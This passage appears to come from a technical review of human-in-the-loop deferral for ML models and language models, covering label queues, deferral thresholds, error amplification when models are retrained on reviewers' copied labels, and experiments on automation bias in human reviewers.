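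Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue just for labels. A new post enters it if the software can't yet tell whether its type is harmful on average, meaning the range of plausible averages extends beyond a small tolerance on both sides of zero. Reviewers always take this post first, but the queue holds only one post at a time so that learning doesn't use up their capacity. In the simulation, this let the software identify the videos as harmful early. Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of staff for labelling instead, because it can't adapt to changing arrivals and can waste reviewers' time.

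The second queue helps most when videos have an intermediate lifetime. If their lifetime is very short, wrong decisions about them do little harm, and if they last nearly as long as text posts, optimism alone gets them reviewed.

With learning, the limit on the average regret becomes, apart from constants and logarithms,

w√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T + √K × ℓ^1.5/T + the smaller of Kℓ/(η²T) and K²ℓ²/T.

Here ℓ stands for the longest lifetime and T for the number of periods. The new symbol η measures how hard the types are to classify. It is the distance from zero of the average harm of the most borderline type, or 1 if that is smaller. The first term comes from the queue and the others from learning, which matters less as T grows. In the example, text posts have an average harm of exactly zero, so η is 0 and the last term is K²ℓ²/T:

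| Periods | Queue term | Learning terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 141 | 4,077 | 4,219 |
| 10 million | 141 | 46 | 188 |
| 1 billion | 141 | 1 | 142 |

The guarantee is nearly meaningless over the simulation's 100,000 periods, because guessing on every text post results in a loss of only 5,000 per post.

A real platform would also have far more than two types if every combination of features counted as a separate type. Lykouris and Weng therefore assume that expected harm is a weighted sum of d features, so a label for one type also helps estimate the harm of others. For the queue, they combine types with similar review times into G groups. The limit then depends on G and d instead of K, but it has an extra term for differences in review speed within a group.

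A random audit is still needed alongside the label queue. Once the software has classified a type as harmless, posts of that type no longer enter the queue. This is safe in the model because the harm of each type follows a fixed distribution. On a real platform, a harmless type could become harmful later, and its posts would still not enter the queue.

### A deferral rule for language models

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions, with human experts as the fallback. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the system picks the most common one. The confidence score is the share of the 20 answers that agree with it, and can take 21 values. The system learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level only from deferred questions, after an expert has answered them.

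The cost of each round is

c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y).

B is the number of questions in the queue, A is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the main tests, keeping one question waiting for one round costs 0.03 (c_hold), an expert review costs 0.25 (c_exp), and a wrong answer costs 1 (c_e). The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

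The best rule defers when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the review plus all the extra waiting it causes. Without a queue, this is Chow's rule, and the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. With a queue, the threshold falls as questions pile up. It is easiest to calculate for the last round, when no later questions can arrive:

| Questions waiting | Review cost plus waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
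|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the question goes to an expert when the queue is empty, but the user gets the model's answer when three questions are already waiting.

This rule requires an estimate of the model's accuracy at each level. The greedy rule, as Saketos and colleagues call it, uses the share of right answers among the reviews so far. A single lucky label can cause lock-in under the greedy rule. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some level, the first review has a 40% chance of putting the average at 100%, and deferrals at that level then stop unless reviews already in the queue lower the average.

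The cautious rule replaces the average with a lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews. If n reviews have an average of a, the bound is the smallest q for which

n × [a × ln(a/q) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

The expression in square brackets measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would explain an average of a. For T = 100,000 questions, the right-hand side is about 14, and an average of 80% gives these bounds:

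| Reviews | Right answers | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 24% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 55% |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 70% |

Even if every review finds a right answer, it takes 39 reviews to get the bound above 69%. Saketos and colleagues call this approach pessimistic because it assumes the worst about the model, while Lykouris and Weng call theirs optimistic because it assumes the best about a review. In both approaches, a lack of labels usually leads to more deferrals. But the pessimistic approach's low estimates also make places in the queue look more valuable, so the system sometimes saves a place it should have used.

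For K confidence levels, the total regret of the cautious rule grows at most like K × ln T / γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero gap between the accuracy at any level and a threshold that the best rule would use. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, regret grows at most like √(K × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Increasing T from 100,000 questions to a million multiplies the first expression by 1.2 and the second by 3.2. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these growth rates.

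### Test results

Saketos and colleagues tested the rules on three sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exams (MedMCQA). They used three small models from the Qwen family. The table gives the total regret after 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs, with a wrong answer costing 1:

| Model and questions | Cautious | Less cautious variant | Greedy | Score taken as accuracy | Queue ignored |
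|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, NuminaMath | 299 | 115 | 1,141 | 102 | 23,363 |

On the medical questions, the greedy rule had 22 times the regret of the cautious one. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of questions, because the system never corrected its early mistakes. In separate runs, going from 10,000 to 200,000 questions raised the greedy rule's regret from 234 to 4,718 and the cautious rule's from 52 to 115.

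Learning isn't always worthwhile in a short run. On NuminaMath, where the confidence score is fairly informative, a system that treated the score as the accuracy did better than the cautious rule with both models in the table. On the medical questions, the score is nearly useless, and even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. An operator needs labels to find out which of these situations applies.

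The less cautious variant had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. It widens the margin for a level when many questions at that level have gone by without a review. For example, after five reviews with five right answers, the variant may stop deferring for a while, but by about the 31st question at that level the bound drops below 69% again, and the variant can defer again and collect more labels. This happens only at levels with few labels. After 40 right answers out of 40, the bound would stay above 69% for about 87 million questions, so this variant would also miss a later drop in the model's accuracy, and an operator would still need random audits.

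The last column shows a learning rule that was cautious about accuracy but ignored the queue. When the experts finished a review in only 20% of rounds, this rule had a regret of 10,060 after 50,000 medical questions, compared with 66 for the cautious rule. It filled the queue with questions of little value, and while the queue was full, the system had to use the model's answer, however doubtful. When the experts answered every deferred question immediately, the difference nearly disappeared, with a regret of 158 for this rule and 113 for the cautious rule.

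### Fewer deferrals, more regret

In all nine combinations, the greedy runs that deferred less had more regret, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.85. On NuminaMath with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of questions deferred ranged from 15% to 31%, and regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Every run used the same model and pool of questions, so a low deferral rate could not mean that the model was better. The runs differed only by chance, including which early answers happened to be right and therefore which levels locked in. An operator who watched only the deferral rate would have mistaken some of the worst runs for the best.

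A model that really is better also produces fewer labels. Halfway through a run on GSM8K, using the cautious rule for both models, the system had collected 9,901 labels for Qwen3-0.6B but only 2,649 for the more accurate Qwen3-4B. With fewer labels, the lower bounds for the larger model were less precise, so the system kept deferring some questions that the best rule would have left to the model. Deferring too often is the safer mistake, but evidence about a good model still accumulates slowly. An operator whose model improves with retraining would presumably see the same effect.

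Slow reviews have a similar effect on the labels. In a test with artificial data, Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for each round of waiting from 0.005 to 0.5. The share of the 50,000 questions that the system deferred fell from 50% to 23%, and the number of labels fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. The share of questions answered correctly, counting every deferred question as correct, fell from 91% to 81%.

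The length of the queue is a poor guide to whether there are enough reviewers, because a rule that responds to the queue keeps it short by deferring less. Another artificial test varied how fast the experts worked:

| Chance of finishing a review per round | Average queue | Average accuracy threshold | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 27% | 77% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 57% | 89% |
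| 100% | 0 | 87.5% | 99% |

The first two systems had equally short queues, but the slower one gave many more wrong answers. Regret doesn't show understaffing either, because it compares the system with a benchmark that has the same reviewers. When Saketos and colleagues set a higher penalty for a review than for a wrong answer, the system deferred nothing and got 32% of the questions wrong, yet its regret was zero.

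### Perfect reviewers and a fixed model

Both papers assume that reviewers are always right. Lykouris and Weng name reviewers of varying skill as an open problem. The lower confidence bound does not protect against consistent errors in the labels. If the model is right half the time at some level and the experts wrongly approve half of its errors, its accuracy measured from the labels is 75%, and with enough reviews the bound will rise above 69% and the deferrals will stop. Saketos and colleagues also assume that every question takes equally long to review, although the questions on which the model's confidence is lowest may also be the hardest for the experts.

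In Lykouris and Weng's model, the labels change how the software classifies posts only by updating an average for each type or the weights of a few features. Saketos and colleagues keep the language model fixed and update only the deferral rule. If an operator also retrained the model on the experts' answers, its accuracy at each confidence level could change, and the earlier reviews would describe a model no longer in use.

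## Simulations of repeated retraining

The theory so far mostly assumes that reviewers are right. Simulations can drop this assumption and retrain a model many times on labels that its own answers have influenced. Most of them model loops similar to a fallback loop, except that every case gets a label, not just the deferred ones. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) simulates deferral itself.

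### How copied errors add up

A simple recursion shows why copying matters. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a finding. Suppose reviewers accept the model's answer without checking it with probability a, and otherwise decide for themselves with an error rate of h. Each retraining reproduces the errors in the labels and adds b of its own. If the model's error rate is m, the rate after the next retraining is

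m(next) = a × m + (1 − a) × h + b.

The error rate settles at h + b/(1 − a). The table uses h = 5% and b = 1%. Its last column gives the share of the model's suggestions that reviewers would change once the error rate has settled. The calculation assumes there are only two possible answers and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's.

| Answers copied (a) | Model's error settles at | Suggestions changed |
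|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 7% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 15% | 1.9% |

The least accurate model scores highest when measured against its own labels. If a department calibrated the model's scores against the clerks' decisions in the last row, the model's confidence would be 98%, although its true accuracy is 85%, and it would stop deferring cases.

The long-run error depends heavily on the copying rate when that rate is high. Increasing the rate from 50% to 55% raises the error only from 7% to 7.2%, but increasing it from 90% to 95% raises the error from 15% to 25%. If reviewers copy everything, the error grows by one percentage point per retraining without levelling off. The growth is also slow enough to miss. At a copying rate of 90%, a model that starts with a 6% error rate takes a year of monthly retraining to reach 12.5%.

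The recursion is a rough model that assumes each retraining uses only new labels and that b doesn't depend on the number of labels. It also treats all false labels alike, although, unlike copied mistakes, random ones partly average out.

### Clinicians who follow a wrong prediction

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated clinicians trusting a model's predictions of which patients will die. They used 31,269 patient records from 1996 to 2019 from the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died. When the model wrongly predicts death and the clinician trusts it, the simulation changes the patient's label from survival to death, on the reasoning that the clinician may switch to palliative care and the patient then dies for lack of treatment. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the label, because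 the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

The model's threshold is initially set so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors. If clinicians always trust the model, then of 1,000 new patients, 100 die of their illness, and the simulation adds 180 deaths among the 900 who would have survived. Nearly two-thirds of the death labels in the first update are therefore false.

With logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, the share of survivors wrongly flagged rose steadily over 50 updates. But the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random one who survives, stayed about the same, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. The model still ranked patients in nearly the same order but flagged patients further down the ranking. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update to bring the share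 of wrongly flagged survivors back to 20%, but this didn't help much because they set it on data that included the false labels.

Copying did lower the AUC of another type of model, a random forest. Without copying, the model updated yearly did much better than a version trained only on the first two years, but with copying it did worse than that version.

Adam and colleagues tried copying rates from 50% to 100% and found that the false positive rate (the share of survivors wrongly flagged) rose more slowly when clinicians copied the model less often. The clinicians' own false positive rate made little difference, whether it was 1% or 20%. In another test, the simulated clinicians trusted the model less when its false positive rate on the original, clean data went up. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The random forest's threshold kept rising to offset the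 false labels, so it flagged fewer survivors in the original data. As a result, the clinicians trusted it more while it got worse on new patients.

They also propose a test for copying, which checks whether the model catches a larger share of recorded deaths after deployment than before. A rise could mean that the labels have started to follow the predictions. With 1,000 training records and an initial false positive rate of 20%, the test needed 20 new records to detect the loop, but at 5% it needed 440. A real improvement in the model would also raise this share, so distinguishing the two requires independent labels.

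### What slows error amplification

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with neural networks and added two public datasets, one on incomes and one on credit risk. In most of the runs, every false positive is assumed to become a label, which is the worst case.

One comparison did vary the copying rate. A network that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors becoming labels, deteriorated considerably less than a network that wrongly flagged 10%, with all of those errors becoming labels. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the labels kept different errors. A lower copying rate removes errors at random, including those about which the model is most confident, while a stricter threshold removes only the errors closest to it. The simulation did not include deferral,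 but the result suggests that correcting a random share of the errors in a fallback loop could do more good than correcting the same number near the threshold, which is an argument for random audits.

A threshold that looks best at deployment can be a poor choice later. The F1 score balances how many deaths the model catches against how many of its warnings are right. On the hospital data, the model wrongly flagged 19% of survivors at the threshold with the highest F1 score. A stricter threshold, at which it wrongly flagged 9%, had a slightly lower score at first but gave a better model on average after 2002. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend simulating several rounds of retraining before choosing a threshold.

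Larger networks deteriorated more because they can memorise false labels. A network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data with clean labels, but it deteriorated much faster when errors were copied and the initial false positive rate was 20%. Standard methods against overfitting reduced the damage substantially. When the initial false positive rate was 10%, network size had no clear effect.

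Updating the hospital's model more often did more harm only when each update used a recent window of data instead of all the data since the beginning. Suppose the accounts department has 10,000 correctly labelled invoices and adds 500 fallback labels a month, 10% of them false. After a year, 600 of its 16,000 labels are false, or just under 4%. If it trains only on the last six months of labels, 10% are false. But old labels become outdated when suppliers or accounting rules change.

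Copied errors are hard to find. Adam and colleagues tested two methods that score each label by how much it improves or worsens the model's performance on clean data, and a third that discards positive predictions with low confidence. All three found random mistakes in the income data better than chance, but they did worse on copied errors. On the credit data, none found copied errors better than chance.

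The crude remedy of dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best on the hospital data. It also discards the correct warnings, so the retraining data contain few new examples of deaths the model can already predict. The same remedy worked best in the 2020 paper, but there it improved the AUC even when no copying took place, so some of its success may be peculiar to this dataset.

Another method adjusts for the expected share of false labels during training. If 20% of true negatives end up with a positive label, training compares each label with 0.2 + 0.8p instead of the model's estimate p. An estimate of 0.5 then counts as 0.6, so a positive label that may be false raises the model's estimate less. Adam and colleagues recommend this method because it adds almost no computation, although it helped less on the income data. It requires a good estimate of the share of false labels,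 which an operator can't get from copied labels alone.

To measure copying directly, they suggest asking clinicians for their opinion on a small random group of patients just before and just after they see the prediction. Asking only afterwards would not work, since the prediction may already have changed their minds.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

A model's correct predictions can also bias its later training data when people act on them. Suppose the accounts software flags any type of invoice with an estimated 20% or higher risk of double payment. One type has a true risk of 30%. The clerks check the flagged invoices and prevent two-thirds of the double payments, so the records show a rate of 10%. If the department retrains the software on last month's records, it stops flagging this type, the rate goes back to 30%, and the next retraining brings the flags back. The records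 are accurate, but the software treats the rate after checking as the risk without checking. Liley, Emerson and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021).

Prevented outcomes make a model's warnings look less accurate than they are, and copied errors have the opposite effect. If both happen in the same system, the two effects can partly cancel in the statistics, and the operator may see nothing unusual.

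*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest simulation of prevented outcomes, which used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Boston hospital. It is a preprint, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a version in 2023. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. The key assumption is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to prevent the outcome. The main runs also assume that 1% of patients whom the model correctly classifies as safe suffer the outcome because of neglect.

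In the main example, a model predicts deaths after admission to intensive care in Boston. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the model had an AUC of 0.74 after one retraining, compared with 0.82 if nobody had acted on its warnings. Its specificity, the share of survivors it doesn't flag, was 27% instead of 44%. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 60% with no interventions, 48% at a rate of 5%, and 41% at a rate of 50%. Most of the loss therefore appears at a rate of 5%, and raising the rate tenfold adds fairly little.

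This pattern is odd if prevented deaths are the only cause, and neglect may explain part of it. If 10% of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of those 100, preventing 5% of the 90 deaths changes four or five labels. With a specificity of 60%, the model leaves 540 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and if 1% of them die of neglect, about five more labels change. At the lowest rate, about half of the changed labels would therefore come from neglect rather than from correct warnings. These would also do more harm, because each adds a death to which the model gave a low risk. Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so it has to drop, and more survivors get flagged. They say that retraining does harm even without neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

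Data from a deployed model suggest a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration among patients on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, and used the results to set the rates in a simulation of retraining. An effective intervention rate of 10% best matched what they observed. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up over time. The two studies differ in their patients, models and assumptions about neglect, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. I give more weight to the smaller figure because its intervention rate comes from a hospital that used the model.

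Prevented outcomes can affect other models too. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warns of acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. The training data for a later model of mortality contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, the first model's warnings prevented 185 of those 404 deaths, and the later model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The later model's developers might not know that an earlier model had changed their data.

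One possible remedy is to record which warnings people acted on. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping the patients with those warnings from the training data, and also tried marking them with an extra input to the model. Neither fully restored performance after retraining, and the model tended to rely too much on the extra input. Colacci and colleagues dropped patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and report that this may help. However, this removes genuine false alarms along with the prevented outcomes, so the model can't learn from the false alarms.

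Copying is the main danger in a fallback loop whose labels are the reviewers' own decisions, such as cost categories for invoices. Prevented outcomes matter when the system later records what happened, such as whether there was fraud, a double payment or illness.

### A limit on growing bias

Copying need not make a model worse forever. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study models that train on data from the internet, where some people post the models' own outputs. In each round, the training set gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model (so m no longer stands for an error rate). The developer then retrains on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, such as how often the model labels the person in a photograph as female, and prove that it never differs from the bias in the human labels by more than

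(m + k)/m × δ.

Here δ is the maximum possible difference between a newly trained model's bias and the bias in its training data. The proof also requires that δ not grow as the dataset gets larger.

The formula follows from the same arithmetic as the recursion. Suppose the bias in the training data has settled at e above the human level. The model adds δ, so its labels are e + δ above the human level, and they make up k/(m + k) of the new data. The human labels add no excess, so e = k/(m + k) × (e + δ). Solving for e gives a bias of δ × k/m in the data and δ × (m + k)/m in the model. If a is the share of labels that come from the model, the multiplier on δ for the model's bias is 1/(1 − a), as before. It is 2 when half of the labels come from the model and 5 when 80% do.

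The condition on δ is a form of calibration that requires the model's answers, rather than its confidence scores, to match the proportions of its training labels. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, so δ is 33 percentage points. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time has a δ of zero, and the loop stays stable. But random picks are right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing "nurse". An operator may therefore have to accept lower accuracy now to keep the model stable later.

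Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both runs because the dataset grew tenfold, so a loop can make a model more accurate and more biased at the same time.

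The second task was much less stable. In photographs of activities where people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female, the first model gave that label to 90%. With a δ of 20 points, the bound is above 100% for both mixtures, so it is uninformative. After 16 rounds, the models labelled 97% of subjects as female when 80% of new labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. Even a fairly large share of human labels didn't help much, because the first model was already so biased.

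In the third task, a small language model (GPT-2) completed sentences, and one measure of bias was the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked words at random from the more likely options, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the bound allowed. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can only underestimate the true value. Deliberately overfitting the model brought the average down to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

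These tests use a random sample of examples, not just the cases where the model is least certain. Always picking the likeliest answer distorts the proportions most in those uncertain cases. For example, if the software suggests "repairs" for every invoice that has a 60% chance of being for repairs, its suggestions overstate the share of repairs among those invoices by 40 percentage points. I therefore expect δ to be larger among deferred cases than across the whole stream, though these experiments don't measure it.

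### When deferral experts supply the training labels

Keswani and colleagues consider a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable training data. A few employees judge the first applicants, and the system learns from their decisions and gradually takes over, while still deferring uncertain cases to the same employees. Keswani and colleagues call this a closed deferral pipeline. It contains a classifier and a deferrer, which assigns each expert, including the classifier, a weight for each type of case. The pipeline's final answer becomes the training label, and experts who agree with it gain weight while the others lose it.

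Suppose 75% of the experts are biased against one group of applicants and judge its members correctly only half the time, but are always right about the other group. The remaining 25% have the opposite bias. If the system picks one expert at random for each case, it is right about 87.5% of applicants from the favoured group and 62.5% from the disadvantaged one. Keswani and colleagues prove that, on average, training doesn't reduce this 25-point gap.

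This happens because the label is the chosen expert's own answer, so the expert always agrees with it and gains weight just by being chosen. When an applicant is from the disadvantaged group, choosing an expert with no bias against that group raises later accuracy three times as much as choosing a biased expert lowers it. But the system chooses biased experts three times as often, so the gains and losses cancel.

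This holds only on average, and a single run could have either outcome, because experts who happen to be chosen early are more likely to be chosen again. Mathematicians model such processes by repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. Adam and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Ensign and colleagues (2018), in which a police force sends its patrols wherever it has discovered crimes. Even if crime rates in two areas differ only slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Police then stop discovering crimes in the other area, which is similar to lock-in.

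Majority votes don't necessarily solve the problem. If two of three clerks always book leased machines as purchases, the majority label is wrong every time, and the clerk who gets it right is given less weight for disagreeing. The biased experts in the proof cause less trouble because they only guess and don't all make the same mistake.

The proposed remedy is to set the experts' starting weights using some knowledge of who is good at what, such as an employee's field or the dialect a moderator speaks. In the hiring example, if a biased expert's starting weight is a fifth of an unbiased one's, the initial gap shrinks from 25 points to about 16. In a test with artificial data and two experts, each good at one type of case, even weak initial information (weights of 0.6 and 0.4) raised accuracy to 92%, from 60% with equal weights. With the unequal weights, the classifier learned to handle most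 of the cases it could tell apart, and the system continued to send the others to the right expert.

A second test used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators, 30 of them better at standard English and 10 better at African-American English. When the system started out knowing two suitable moderators for each dialect, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for random committees of five. It improved on the random committees from 66% to 72% for one dialect and from 87% to 88% for the other. The paper gives the higher figures for African-American English, although most of the moderators are worse at it. Based on the moderators' stated error rates, a random committee should be right about 66% of the time on African-American English and 88% on standard English, so the paper probably has the two dialects' names swapped.

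No real people took part in these tests. Keswani and colleagues explain that public datasets lack the information about individual annotators that they would need. Unlike in the accounts department's loop, every case produces a label, so once the classifier has most of the weight, it trains largely on its own answers. Saketos and colleagues collected labels only for deferred questions, but they never retrained the language model.

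Finally, the simulated experts never see the classifier's answer, so they can't copy it. In the recursion, a copying rate of zero gives the lowest error. An office that shows its clerks a filled-in suggestion can't assume they will never copy it.

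## Experiments on the people who give the labels

The calculations and simulations so far had to assume how often reviewers copy the model and how often they make mistakes of their own. Experiments with people can measure both. Designers often use decisions that people made without a deferral system to estimate how well the system will work. These estimates are reliable only if people decide the same way when the system defers cases to them.

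### Labels for the hardest cases

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind can set off the camera. A model judged whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred when its score fell in a middle range. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. Its guesses were right for 98% of the photographs it kept and 58% of those it deferred.

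The researchers then asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge 80 deferred photographs each. Every participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that half the guesses were wrong.

With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Individual volunteers who had earlier labelled a broader set of these photographs matched the consensus about 96% of the time. An operator who took 96% as the accuracy of fallback labels would greatly overestimate it, since around four in ten were wrong.

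The notice alone raised accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think that participants realised the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder, but didn't record how long people took. Showing participants the guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the notice.

Compared with no message, a wrong guess from the model, shown on its own, lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right guess raised it by only 5.1. Participants tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. Without seeing a guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which left them poorly equipped to reject a wrong guess. The guess also influenced them more when they were unsure, changing about 12% of low-confidence answers and 5% of high-confidence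 ones.

If the two effects stayed the same at other accuracy levels, showing the guess would improve decisions once the model was right on more than 63% of deferred cases (5.1 × 0.63 is about equal to 8.7 × 0.37). In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the model's guess is right on 70% of the deferred ones, so showing it would raise the reviewers' accuracy by about one point. But more of their remaining errors would match the model's own, which are the most important ones to correct in retraining. Showing the guess may therefore be the best choice for deciding current cases but the wrong one for collecting labels.

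Bondi and colleagues do not expect these effects to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. The notice helped both, but their results otherwise followed a slightly different pattern.

### Labels that follow the suggestion

The effect can be much larger when the right answer depends on interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "getting back to normal" for a person's motivation. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options already on the form.

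Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, 40% were applied by a majority of the five workers when they worked alone. When they saw the suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. With the highlighted options, the share that all five applied rose from 8% to 38%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

Carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Workers failed 11.6% of the simple comprehension questions, with no significant difference between the groups. Those with suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for those without, although they had an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. They also felt more confident in their answers.

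Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of majority labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. A test with Llama 3.1, another language model, gave a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79.

Copied suggestions can make a retrained model look better than it is. The operator usually sets aside some of the fallback labels for testing, and these contain copied suggestions just as the training labels do. If the new model reproduces the old model's mistakes, the test counts many of them as correct.

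Copied labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose the accounts department has 1,000 deferred invoices with two possible categories. The model in use is right on 700, and the clerks accept 150 of its 300 wrong suggestions but make no other mistakes. Measured against their labels, its accuracy is 85%. A rival model is right on 750, and its errors are independent of the first model's. It agrees with three-quarters of the 850 correct labels and a quarter of the 150 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 67.5%, and the department would reject it even though it is the better model.

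Using a second language model as the grader doesn't guarantee independence either. Llama scored 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against people who worked alone. The two models evidently shared some labeling tendencies that the workers did not.

The changed labels could also mislead anyone who used them to study the conversations. People working alone labeled 4 excerpts as being about basing vaccine decisions on data, while people with text suggestions labeled 19 that way.

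The experiment does not show which set of labels is better. Workers agreed only moderately even without suggestions, and GPT-4 may have helped some of them understand the categories. The experiment also covered whole sets of excerpts, not just those on which a model was unsure. The workers had no special knowledge of the subject, and an accountant with a purchase order at hand may be harder to sway.

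### A blank where the prediction would be

If a system hides its suggestion to avoid biasing people, they may still infer something from its absence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

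Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one of the model's three predictions was potentially harmful, which nearly always meant it was wrong. A random 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced the potentially harmful ones. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

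The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about 11 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the visible predictions drew their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group had more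 physicians and more older clinicians.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from the other columns. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. It shows that withholding wrong predictions prevented many unnecessary treatments but did not reduce missed ones. It does not show that the deferral notice caused the missed treatments. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system has only its confidence score, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, not treating patients.

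If a hospital stored such decisions as fallback labels, 42% of the deferred conditions that were present would enter the training data as absent. These errors are all false negatives, so retraining on them could lead to lock-in.

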